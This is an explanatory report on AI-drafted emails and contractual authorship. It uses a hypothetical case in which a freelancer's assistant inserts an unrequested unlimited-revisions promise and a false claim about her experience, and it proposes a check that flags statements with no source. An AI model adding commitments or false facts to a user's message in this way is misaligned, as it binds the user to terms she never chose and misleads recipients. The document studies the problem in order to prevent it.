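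OpenAI won the next prominent case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court in May 2025. The radio host Mark Walters had sued for defamation after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and it falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling money. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, had quickly established that the accusation was false, and never published it. The court also found no negligence by OpenAI and no damage to Walters. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers these fairly conventional grounds, which leave open how much legal weight an AI disclaimer should carry.

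In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany issued a preliminary injunction against the AI company xAI over a post by its chatbot, Grok. The post, on the social network X, had falsely claimed that taxpayers financed the campaign group Campact. The court treated it as a statement for which xAI was responsible.

English courts have not yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The taskforce expects them to ask whether a business presented the chatbot as speaking for it or adopted what it said. That question is easier to answer in Maya's case than in the others, because her client received an email from Maya, under Maya's name, about Maya's career, and never dealt with a chatbot or saw a warning.

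### Objective standards for people who use AI

It is hard to prove that someone knew a statement was false even when they wrote it themselves. If a program wrote it and nobody checked it, there may be no one with a guilty mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that this could leave people free to cause harm through AI. They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires knowledge, purpose or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care.

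They mainly argue that the purpose of subjective tests doesn't apply to programs. Legal tests sometimes depend on what a speaker actually knew because people who fear liability for honest mistakes may stop saying valuable things. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They add that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human helper with an AI.

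Ayres and Balkin accept that human users do have intentions. For defamation, they would keep the ordinary rules for a person who publishes an AI's output, but expect that person to take reasonable steps to verify it. They say models may one day be reliable enough to make such checks unnecessary. That may happen sooner for general knowledge than for claims like Maya's, which she could check from memory in a second. If her assistant had warned her that nothing in her files supported the number, she would have even less excuse for missing the error.

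For contracts in England, section 2(1) already does much of what they want, and more strictly, since Maya must pay unless she can prove she reasonably believed the statement. Their proposal would make more difference where the law now requires fraud, for example when a careless AI-written statement misleads an investor in the US. Lord Herschell's judgment contains the strongest objection to extending liability there. He saw a good case for making company directors pay for careless statements, but he wanted Parliament to create that liability openly, because calling carelessness fraud would blur an important distinction. His objection also applies to AI drafts, because a designer who overlooks a false number hasn't lied, even though she may cause the same loss as one who knowingly leaves it in.

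In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that AI conduct can usefully count as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat such conduct as intentional. This would not make the program a legal person. According to Jones Walker, responsibility would fall on identifiable people or institutions, such as developers and users.

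This approach fits an autonomous agent that misleads buyers for weeks to meet a sales target better than Maya's assistant, which put one wrong number in one email. It could also be unfair to users, because if a court attributed the assistant's apparent intention to Maya, she could become a fraudster through a strategy she neither chose nor knew about. Ayres and Balkin's approach at least depends on whether she behaved reasonably, which she can control.

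## What it takes to be the author of an agreement

Courts would probably hold Maya to a revisions clause she never noticed, and could make her pay for a number she never believed. The clause still wouldn't be her promise in the ordinary sense. Legal scholars disagree about how far contract law depends on what people actually mean, and language models are a new test case.

### Two programs and a thousand widgets

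James Toomey's *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts* (2026) attacks a strong version of the objective theory, on which outward signs of agreement are enough for a contract, whatever anybody thinks. As David Hoffman summarises the argument in *Agentic...Zombies?*, Toomey imagines one language model writing "I can do 1,000 widgets for $1,000" and another replying "You got a deal!" An onlooker would say that they had agreed, so the strong theory implies a contract that courts should enforce. Toomey thinks this is absurd and concludes that the theory is wrong.

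Toomey's first reason is that the models' words may mean nothing, because communication requires someone who intends to communicate. If clouds happened to form an English sentence, nobody would have said anything. The second is that the usual grounds for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on them, all concern beings with minds. Two programs that nobody is using have no choices to respect and lose nothing if the deal fails. The second reason seems stronger, since people can understand a machine's sentence, as Maya's client did.

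Toomey's alternative comes from the late Lawrence Solan's *Contract as Agreement* (2007). Solan thought contract law exists to enforce real agreements, and that the objective test is a rule of evidence for finding them. On this view, the court in *Lucy v. Zehmer* ignored the seller's claim that he was joking because a seller who regrets a sale has a strong motive to lie about having joked.

To support this, Solan compared cases that differed in three ways: whether a reasonable person would infer a promise, whether the speaker meant one, and whether the listener believed there was one. He argued that courts enforce what both people understood as a promise, however odd the wording. An American judge once wrote that two traders may use "one Caterpillar D9G tractor" to mean 500 railway cars of watermelons, as long as both understand it that way. If only appearances mattered, courts would enforce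 every apparent promise and nothing else.

Courts are also reluctant to impose a deal that the evidence shows nobody made. In *Bailey v. West* (1969), a farmer boarded a racehorse that its buyer was trying to return, and sued the buyer for the cost. The circumstances suggested a contract, but the farmer lost because he had known from the start that the buyer would not pay.

Solan makes one exception, for a speaker who did not mean to make a promise but led the listener to reasonably believe she had. Maya's revisions clause fits this exception exactly. So even under Solan's theory she is bound by the clause, but this is to protect her client, not because she agreed to it.

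Solan's reading describes only part of the law. Cohen, in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, finds four objective theories in use, including the evidentiary one, and treats the focus on outward words and conduct as the traditional understanding. Toomey's example shows that appearances alone are a poor basis for contract, but courts may still have reasons to rely on them other than finding real agreement.

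### Hoffman's replies

Hoffman accepts most of Toomey's theory but thinks the example is too easy, because two programs that nobody is using will never end up in court. For programs that people do use, he points to section 14 of UETA, which lets electronic agents make contracts. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Toomey regards this as a fiction that needs its own justification. Ian Kerr made a similar complaint on a University of Ottawa blog in 2015, writing that people whose bots make contracts don't know when an offer will go out or what it will contain, so they are not "offerors" in any known sense.

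Toomey would still enforce an agreement in which two people consent in advance to whatever a program produces. Hoffman expects many disputes to fall between that case and the widget case. Suppose a company's purchasing program completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause making the company cover its suppliers' losses. The company authorised the program, but nobody there agreed to the clause. Maya's unreviewed email raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

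Hoffman also gives practical reasons for enforcement. Suppliers who have shipped their widgets have relied on the deal, and a separate inquiry into what each buyer really agreed to would be expensive. If "my agent did it, not me" worked as a defence, companies would use such programs more aggressively and disown more of the results.

This seems right, but Toomey could accept most of it. Reliance, cost and convenient excuses are good reasons to hold the company to the clause, but they don't show that anyone at the company meant it. In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik (2026) also separates being bound by a contract from meaning what it says. People who sign an AI-written contract without reading it can be bound by it even if neither side wanted it. Mik also argues that language models can't reason, which is hard to defend given recent models, but the legal point doesn't depend on that claim.

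### Promise, consent and reliance

In *Consensus ad artificialis*, Szilagyi and Pavlović ask whether generative AI only worsens the problems of boilerplate, the mass-produced standard terms that hardly anyone reads, or also raises new ones. They distinguish the person who drafts a contract with AI, the person who has to take the resulting terms, and the person who uses AI instead of a lawyer. Maya looks like a drafter, but for the revisions clause she is also a taker, because her own assistant supplied a term she hadn't chosen. Part of their answer draws on older theories of why contracts bind, which differ in how much the sender has to know and intend.

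Charles Fried argued in the 1980s that contracts bind people because they are promises, and that holding people to their promises respects their freedom to commit themselves. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*, holds that to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication, and to give the other person a right to performance. Maya had such an intention about the website but not about the revisions. If Fried is right, the revisions clause only looked like a promise, and something else must explain why it binds her.

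Randy Barnett's explanation is consent to be legally bound. In *A Consent Theory of Contract* (1986), he found basic faults in five rival theories, including those based on the will and on reliance. He later turned the argument against Fried in *Contract Is Not Promise; Contract Is Consent*. On Barnett's theory, it matters whether people have shown the other side that they intend to be legally bound. A speaker in the Federalist Society's *The Morality of Contract* gives the example of customers hiring a car, who know that the papers they sign are binding and can know this without reading them. Maya likewise knew that her email would commit her to a job.

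Barnett also argues against letting private intentions decide, in a passage that *Contract as Agreement* quotes. If they did, promisors could enforce a deal when it suited them and otherwise produce evidence that they had meant something else. This is a good argument for binding Maya to the whole email. But even on Barnett's theory, she can consent to be bound without having chosen each term.

If reliance is what matters, Maya is responsible because her client read the email and stopped looking for another designer, and her state of mind hardly matters. A court might reason similarly if she had left her account open on a library computer and a stranger had accepted the job in her name, yet nobody would call her the author of that email. Of the three theories, Fried's comes closest to explaining authorship, because people can't intend to take on an obligation they don't know about.

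### Speaking in borrowed words

None of this requires authors to choose their own words. According to the Language Log post *The writer I hired was a plagiarist!*, people judge a student's essay by who wrote it, but a politician's or executive's text by who owns it. A business email is like the politician's text, since Maya's client wants to know what she will do, not how well she writes.

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) extended this idea to machines when programs that gave driving directions were a leading example. Nickel proposed that the machine supplies the content and form of an utterance, while its force (what makes it a promise or an assertion) comes from the person or company responsible for it. Nickel compared this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, lets her choose the brand, and answers for what she buys. Nickel also foresaw the excuse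 that worries Hoffman. An airline whose ticketing system missed a price rise might claim that the resulting sales didn't reflect its intentions and so weren't binding.

How much of the wording belongs to the responsible person depends on what they intended. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* begins with a spokesperson who read out Barack Obama's prepared denial that he had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. Obama had authorised the exact words, so the whole statement was his. Ludwig compares a spokesperson who answers questions freely to a ghostwriter. The gist belongs to the person represented, but they may disavow details more specific than they intended. If they know what the spokesperson said and don't disavow it when they have the chance, their silence will often count as endorsement.

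By that standard Maya could disavow the revisions clause, since the gist of her message was only an enthusiastic yes. But Ludwig's account applies only when the audience knows it is hearing from a spokesperson, and Maya's client thought the words were Maya's own. The client's belief is a good reason not to let Maya withdraw the clause at the client's expense, but it doesn't show that she meant it.

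Paterson (2019), in *Group speakers*, distinguishes a "minor speaker", who has the responsibilities of a speech act because others assign them, from a "major speaker", who knowingly takes them on. If a proxy signs people into a contract they don't want, they may accept that it binds them but still look for loopholes, which would be odd if they had freely chosen it. Maya is the major speaker of her acceptance but only a minor speaker of the revisions clause. Paterson accepts that people can take on responsibility in advance, within limits, by authorising a proxy, but "say yes, sound keen" hardly authorises unlimited work.

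### Three conditions of genuine authorship

These accounts suggest a standard that is stricter than the legal one. A sender is the genuine author of a commitment if:

- they know that the message makes it
- they endorse it, meaning that they decide to let it stand as their own
- they had a real chance to change it or leave it out before it took effect

A person can know what a message commits them to without reading it. Maya would know what she had agreed to if she had told her assistant to accept £4,000 and the June deadline and promise nothing else, and it had sent exactly that.

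People can also know about a commitment without endorsing it. A user might spot the revisions clause, tell the assistant to delete it, and find that it went out anyway. But endorsement doesn't require good faith. A designer who leaves the clause in while planning to ignore it is dishonest, but is still its author.

The person must have a realistic chance to change the message. If an assistant shows a long email with a ten-second countdown to a user who is driving, the user has no such chance. It is then hard to tell whether the user endorsed the message or was resigned to it.

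The conditions apply to each commitment separately. Maya is the genuine author of the price and the deadline because she had read them in the client's email, wanted to accept them, and could have edited the reply. She could also have deleted the revisions clause, which helps explain why it is fair to bind her to it. But she didn't know about the clause, so she could not endorse it. Nor is she the genuine author of the claim about six clinic sites, since she never decided to vouch for it.

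If the assistant had sent the email without review, Maya would not have had the chance either. She could still become the author of the clause by reading the sent email before the client replied and letting it stand, since she could have withdrawn the offer. Her position is less clear once the client has written "Great, go ahead". Paterson thinks people can take on words after the fact, like a diner who returns from the restroom to learn that a friend has ordered for her, and treats the order as her own. But a diner can usually still change the order, while Maya would need her client's consent to change the contract.

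### People who sign without reading

Someone who hires a car and signs twelve pages unread is in much the same position as Maya. They know the price and the return date, want the car on those terms, and could go elsewhere, so they are the author of that much. They are not the author of a clause on page nine about damaged tyres. Even if they read the clause, the company wouldn't rewrite it for them. They could only refuse to sign, which is a real option if another company offers better terms, but hardly one if every company at the airport uses the same clause.

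People make contracts like this every day, so it may seem unfair to expect more of someone who uses AI. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, notes how little contract law requires of the parties, and cites the argument that click-to-agree contracts have conditioned people to behave like machines. The article *Contract as Exchange* criticises theories that focus on mental and verbal acts because they fit badly with anonymous mass contracting.

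But the three conditions don't decide which contracts are valid. They are also the same for everyone, so a designer who pastes in a clause from an old contract without reading it fails them too. AI makes them harder to meet because people can send a finished draft without knowing that it makes a promise, which rarely happens when they type the promise themselves.

It also matters who wrote the unread term. Customers expect a car hire company to write its terms in its own interest, but Maya's assistant is supposed to be working for her. Most people would think badly of a secretary who added a promise to a letter and handed it over for signature without mentioning it. Most of the extra work should therefore fall on the assistant, which can compare the draft with Maya's instruction far more easily than she can.

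The objection does defeat a very demanding version of the standard, because nobody knows every legal consequence of an email. English law requires Maya to use reasonable care whether or not she says so, and she wouldn't have learned that by typing the email herself. People also delegate their emails partly to avoid thinking about small things. The user only needs to know and endorse what they would want to decide for themselves. For example, they need to make a separate decision about agreeing to unlimited work for a fixed fee, but not about writing "Happy to answer any questions."

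## How carefully people review and own drafted messages

Users can only endorse a promise they have noticed, so whether Maya is the genuine author of her email depends partly on how carefully people review finished drafts. Researchers have tested this most directly with doctors, because a medical error is easier to score than an unwanted promise.

### Doctors checking drafts

Many patients can write to their doctor through a website called a patient portal, and AI now drafts some of the replies. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 such drafts in a simulation. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the significant errors in four of them. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's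 diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

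These figures also show that editing a draft is different from checking it. If at least 65% of the physicians missed an error and at most 45% sent that draft unedited, then at least a fifth of the physicians changed something and still left the error in. So if Maya had corrected the greeting in her email, that would be weak evidence that she had read the revisions clause.

Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better assistants will make the remaining errors harder to catch. But the study was small and the patients were fictitious. All the physicians also worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own reply.

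Doctors seem choosier in real clinics. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also reports low use in live pilots and that nearly all drafts needed edits. These findings are compatible with the simulation, because a doctor who rejects four out of five drafts may still miss an error in the fifth, especially if it looks right.

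In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) started from 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system, and compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written for a sample of messages. A second AI model estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete. The best drafts would have saved about a quarter of the editing, roughly as much as starting from a colleague's reply. Much of the mismatch between drafts and replies therefore comes from competent people answering the same message differently.

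Seegmiller and colleagues did not observe any doctor editing a draft, and they write that they could not use their models for live messages. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* presents their work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

The result most relevant to Maya concerns care coordination, a category that includes promises such as "We'll reach out after we receive the results." It appeared in 78% of the drafts from models that the researchers had not adapted to the task, but in only 45% of the clinicians' replies. The category covers more than promises, and the models were small enough for a hospital to run itself, so a leading assistant might do better. Still, this is the closest known result to a measure of added commitments, and it suggests that assistants offer more follow-up than the sender would.

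Medicine is an imperfect guide to business email. An expert can spot a medical error in a draft by comparing it with the patient's message, but the revisions clause is wrong only because Maya doesn't want to offer it. She could check the number of clinic sites from memory, but the revisions promise is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary courtesy. The teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* were more willing to give AI work they could check against a textbook or rubric. Maya has no such standard for revisions, and may never have decided how many rounds she would offer.

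### Drafts of emails and opinions

The best recent evidence on work email comes from *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), which analysed emails from 175 full-time employees, 86 in Japan and 89 in the US. Each employee wrote three emails to an imaginary supervisor, such as a request for leave at short notice. They wrote the first without help and could generate a draft for the other two. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before sending, participants had to answer a pop-up question about whether they were sure.

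On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Participants also took on the draft's style. Americans who received an apologetic draft sent a much more apologetic email than the one they had written alone, and Japanese participants who received a blunt draft sent a blunter one.

Keeping most of a draft isn't necessarily careless, since a good draft needs few changes. Sakai and colleagues also analysed only people who chose to generate both drafts, which excluded more than a third of the Americans. One of those excluded said writing the email personally felt "more genuine".

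The drafts contained commitments as well as a style. Both versions of the leave request promised a thorough handover, but one asked for Wednesday to Friday off and the other for Thursday evening to Sunday. Sakai and colleagues scored only style, so they don't report whether participants noticed the dates or meant to promise the handover. Someone could check this using the 771 emails, which they say are available for further research.

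Earlier studies of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output even when it is wrong, mainly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). An exception is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which participants looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. The study compared several kinds of prompt meant to make people think before accepting the output. People who got the "Assumptions" prompts overlooked errors least often, and those who got the "WhatIf" prompts overlooked them most often. That difference was small, and no other pair of groups differed reliably.

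### How drafts influence their senders

A draft can also change what its user wants to say. The best-known experiment used GPT-3, a model from 2020, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a model the researchers had set up to favour one side.

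People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. They wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggestion, so they weren't simply accepting everything. Some also seem to have changed their minds. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those without one. Few noticed the bias. Even when the suggestions went against their own views, only 30% called them unbalanced.

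Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, but the experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't test current models.

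One explanation is that suggestions arrive while people are still deciding what to say. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how suggestions draw writers' attention to particular ideas, which then feel natural to pursue. Wenker worried that smart replies reduce users' agency, but also found that people can gain agency from a tool while losing some to it. For example, someone may finally answer an awkward email because a program suggested the first line.

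The best test with newer models is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph for each person from their numerical rating, their bullet points or their own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

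The writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers about 8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, on 100-point scales, when reading the AI's versions than when reading the writers' own. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme.

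To test whether writers were unaware of these effects, Röttger and colleagues showed some of a further 669 people a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. This suggests that the generic disclaimers AI companies put under their products are unlikely to help much. More specific warnings might still work, since a writer who is told only that AI exaggerates still has to find the exaggerated sentence.

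Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the effect either. A system that generated several versions and chose the least distorted worked better, but users liked the results less. Maya might also like a toned-down version of her email less, because the promises that commit her to extra work also make her sound keen.

### Signing text that feels like someone else's

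People may sign an AI's text without feeling that they wrote it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, in which GPT-3 wrote personal texts such as postcards. Participants generally didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, but they often didn't credit the AI when they named an author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Matching the text to their personal style made no difference to whether they credited the AI.

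This result is also dated. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seem to have identified more closely with the AI's text, perhaps because they had already worked out their opinions or because the newer models wrote better. That study didn't measure ownership in the same way, so it neither replicates nor contradicts the earlier finding.

People can feel that a text is theirs without having meant the commitments it makes. Maya might be proud of the email and not know that it promises unlimited revisions. This is more likely when a draft imitates the user's style, because they have less reason to check it.

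### Blame, credit and trust

In 2020, Hohenstein and Jung found that when a conversation went badly, people held the other person less responsible if they knew that AI had helped write the messages. They concluded that AI can act as a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who use AI deserve less credit for good results but can still deserve full blame for bad ones. This is less forgiving than the pattern Hohenstein and Jung found, but both could be right, because Hohenstein and Jung measured how people react rather than what people deserve.

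In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested reactions to both kinds of message in two experiments with 399 people. Participants read a message in which a fictional friend called John apologised, thanked them, bragged or blamed them. Half of them also saw a label disclosing that AI had helped to write parts of it.

In the larger experiment, the label lowered John's average warmth rating from 5.8 to 4.8 out of 7 when he apologised, and from 5.6 to 4.8 when he thanked someone. When he bragged or blamed someone, he seemed very slightly warmer with the label, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens whatever a message reveals about its sender, good or bad. Their evidence is much stronger for apologies and thanks, where John clearly lost credit for using AI, than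 for bragging and blaming, where the label may not have helped him at all. The label also made him seem less competent.

If Maya told her client that an assistant had added the revisions clause, the client might be less angry with her but also think less of her work. Colleagues can resent unchecked drafts. One worker quoted in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) complained of messages whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another hated labels with a request to verify AI-generated content, because they passed the sender's work to the recipient. Participants in the study of teachers also treated disclosure of AI use as a sign of whether the teacher had reviewed the work. For these recipients, "I used AI and checked every figure" would be more useful than "drafted with AI".

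### Dishonesty by delegation

People may also use an assistant to avoid telling a lie themselves. Köbis and colleagues published experiments on this in *Nature* in 2025. In the basic task, participants reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When a machine reported for them and they could only set it a broad goal, from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, fewer than one in five were honest. Participants who had to give the machine explicit rules were more honest, presumably because they would have had to spell out the lie.

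"Sound keen" is also a broad goal, but comparing Maya to the participants is unfair to her. They knew the true number and could see that aiming for profit meant misreporting it. The comparison better fits a user who gives vague instructions because those produce flattering claims, and who avoids reading the result.

### What nobody has measured

As of December 2026, no known experiment has measured how often senders miss commitments that an assistant has added to their drafts. The physicians were looking at medical errors, and the studies of emails and opinions measured style, editing and readers' impressions. There is also no good estimate of how often current assistants add a promise when given an instruction like Maya's, or how often users who notice one are happy to keep it.

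A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could hire freelancers for a small paid job, let them accept it with an AI draft, and plant an extra promise in some of the drafts. They could then ask the freelancers what they had agreed to, and whether they would have made the extra promise if asked. A comparison group would type their own replies, since people also make careless promises without help. Until someone runs such a study, nobody can say whether Maya's mistake happens in one accepted job in ten or one in a thousand.

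## Flagging commitments and facts the user did not supply

Nobody has counted how often assistants add promises to drafts, but they probably do it because the user's instructions are incomplete. An instruction like "Say yes, sound keen" leaves out most of what an acceptance email contains, so the model fills the gaps, usually with details common in such emails. An assistant can check its draft for promises and facts the user didn't supply and mark them for the user.

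### Why drafts gain content

In *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026), Arbel and Hoffman tested how well people and language models fill gaps in contracts. They hid one term in each of a set of real signed contracts and described a dispute that depended on it. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four outcomes. The first three contracts were a rapper's booking agreement, a law firm's fee agreement and a supply contract for plastic bottles. On these, 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and six leading models 88%. The models did almost as well on 119 other commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026.

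The models relied heavily on which terms are usual. Given only a contract's title, they still chose correctly 68% of the time. In the larger set, they were right about 94% of the time when the hidden term matched the normal market or legal rule, but only 60% when the parties had agreed something unusual. (A model classified the terms as usual or unusual, so that split is only suggestive.) A prominent number could also mislead them. In all 84 runs where a model correctly answered that the buyer had to pay for some surplus bottles, it got the price wrong, nearly always by choosing the price stated elsewhere in the contract.

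Arbel and Hoffman studied contracts rather than emails, but the same ability probably explains Maya's revisions clause. A model that can restore a missing term from common practice can also add a common term that nobody agreed to. Quotes for web design often mention revisions, and promising generous ones suits a keen tone. The parties to the contracts had signed the terms hidden in the experiment, but Maya had made no decision about revisions for a model to recover.

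*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models correctly guessed 41% of the requirements that a prompt left out, but that the guesses varied considerably between prompts. When a new model version replaced an old one, performance got worse almost twice as often on unstated requirements as on stated ones. An assistant that has written Maya's acceptances well for months might therefore start adding promises after an update.

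Asking for several drafts and comparing them wouldn't reliably expose the gap either. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each vaguely described task. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test, all ten programs did the same thing, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed that the description was incomplete. Similarly, ten drafts of Maya's email might all offer unlimited revisions.

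Even users who write their own text and ask for light corrections can get new content. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models essays that students had written in 2021. One student thought that introducing self-driving cars slowly would cause "lingering tension". A model asked to fix only the grammar wrote that the tension would "last until production costs are reduced", a condition the student never mentioned. The models were small and have since been overtaken by newer versions, but it would be sensible to check polished text as well as drafts written from scratch.

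### Checking a draft against its sources

The check has four steps:

1. Split the draft into separate statements.
2. Label each one as a promise, concession, deadline, price, fact or courtesy.
3. Look for its source in the user's instruction, the earlier messages and, for facts, the user's files.
4. Mark anything that has no source.

The third step needs care because a promise requires the user's own decision, even where a reliable record would be enough to support a fact. An email from last year in which Maya offered another client unlimited revisions doesn't show that she wants to offer them again. A message from this client saying "we assume you'll revise until we're happy" wouldn't be enough either, unless Maya's instruction to say yes clearly covered that too.

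It also helps to separate statements with no support from statements that the records contradict. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FilingLoop*, make this distinction when they audit AI-written replies to a financial regulator. On Maya's draft, supposing that the assistant can read her project folder, the check would give these results:

| Statement | Type | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
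| Maya accepts the job | Promise | Her instruction | No flag |
| The fee is £4,000 | Price | The client's offer, which she accepted | No flag |
| She will deliver by 30 June | Deadline | The client's offer, which she accepted | No flag |
| She will revise until the client is satisfied | Promise | None | Flag: no source |
| She has built six clinic sites | Fact | Her folder lists two | Flag: contradicted |
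| She looks forward to starting | Courtesy | "Sound keen" | No flag |

The assistant could then put a note beside the draft:

> Two things in this draft didn't come from you. It promises "revisions until you are satisfied", but neither you nor the client mentioned revisions. It also says you have built six clinic sites, but your project folder lists two.

In its note, the assistant quotes the exact words so Maya can find them, and says where it looked. It doesn't mention the price or the deadline. Both commit her, but she already knows about them.

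### How well programs find promises

Researchers have worked on finding promises in email since at least 2005, mostly to help people keep them. Microsoft's *Cortana reminds you of the important stuff* (2017) announced a feature that spotted sentences such as "I will send you the report by Friday" in mail the user had already sent, when it was too late to reconsider the promise, and suggested a reminder.

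Microsoft researchers later published figures for this kind of detector. In *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email*, Azarbonyad, Sim and White (2019) trained one on emails from the energy company Enron. About 80% of the sentences it flagged were commitments, and it found 77% of all commitments. It did worse when they trained it on one company's email and tested it on another's. In *Smart To-Do*, Mukherjee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) reported 86% and 84% on the same two measures for a newer design.

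These detectors looked for tasks that belong on a to-do list. In the Enron emails, the phrases that best indicated a commitment included "I will", "let you know" and "call you". "Revisions until you are satisfied" contains none of these phrases, and a concession such as a lower price may not create a task.

Language models can detect commitments using a definition instead of typical phrases. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find promises that chatbots make about their own future actions, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow". When the detector flagged a reply, human annotators agreed 94% of the time, but it flagged only 69% of the replies that contained a promise. The detector had no information about the chatbot's tools, and separate rules then decided whether the chatbot could keep the promise. A draft checker could borrow this design by listing the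 commitments before it processes the user's instruction, so that the instruction doesn't influence which commitments it lists. But the results may not carry over to Maya's email, because the detector's instructions excluded text that an assistant writes on a user's behalf.

Comparing a draft with its source is a separate problem. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "some" to "all", and asked four models whether the meaning was unchanged. The models missed the change far more often when the surrounding prose had also been reworded. DeepSeek's model wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the qualifier differed, but 60 of 77 when the surrounding prose differed too. It approved one passage despite noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

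A short checklist covering points such as certainty, frequency and scope reduced DeepSeek's wrong approvals to 1 in 78. With the checklist, two of the other models made no wrong approvals, but the fourth still wrongly approved 19 of 80. None of the four was a leading model, and some of the rewrites may have contained other changes. The results are still a good reason to check a draft statement by statement, because an email written from a four-word instruction is a very extensive rewrite. The checklist may also lead models to reject acceptable changes, since one model using it rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

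### A note, a blank or softer wording

A note leaves the promise in the draft, so it goes out unless the user removes it. If the draft instead had a blank, as in "The fee includes [number] rounds of revisions", Maya would have to choose the number herself.

Some tools already prompt users for missing content. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes one that turns an incoming email into questions with suggested answers, then drafts a reply from the answers the user chooses. *In With the Old* (2026) tests whether a model can identify which required elements a legal text lacks and prompt the user for them.

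Blanks work best when the message needs the information. Maya's acceptance doesn't have to mention revisions, so a blank there would make her negotiate something her client may never have raised. The number of clinic sites suits a blank better, because she can fill it in from memory. Too many blanks would leave her writing the email herself. She might also leave a blank unfilled when she sends it, although the client would then at least see that something was missing.

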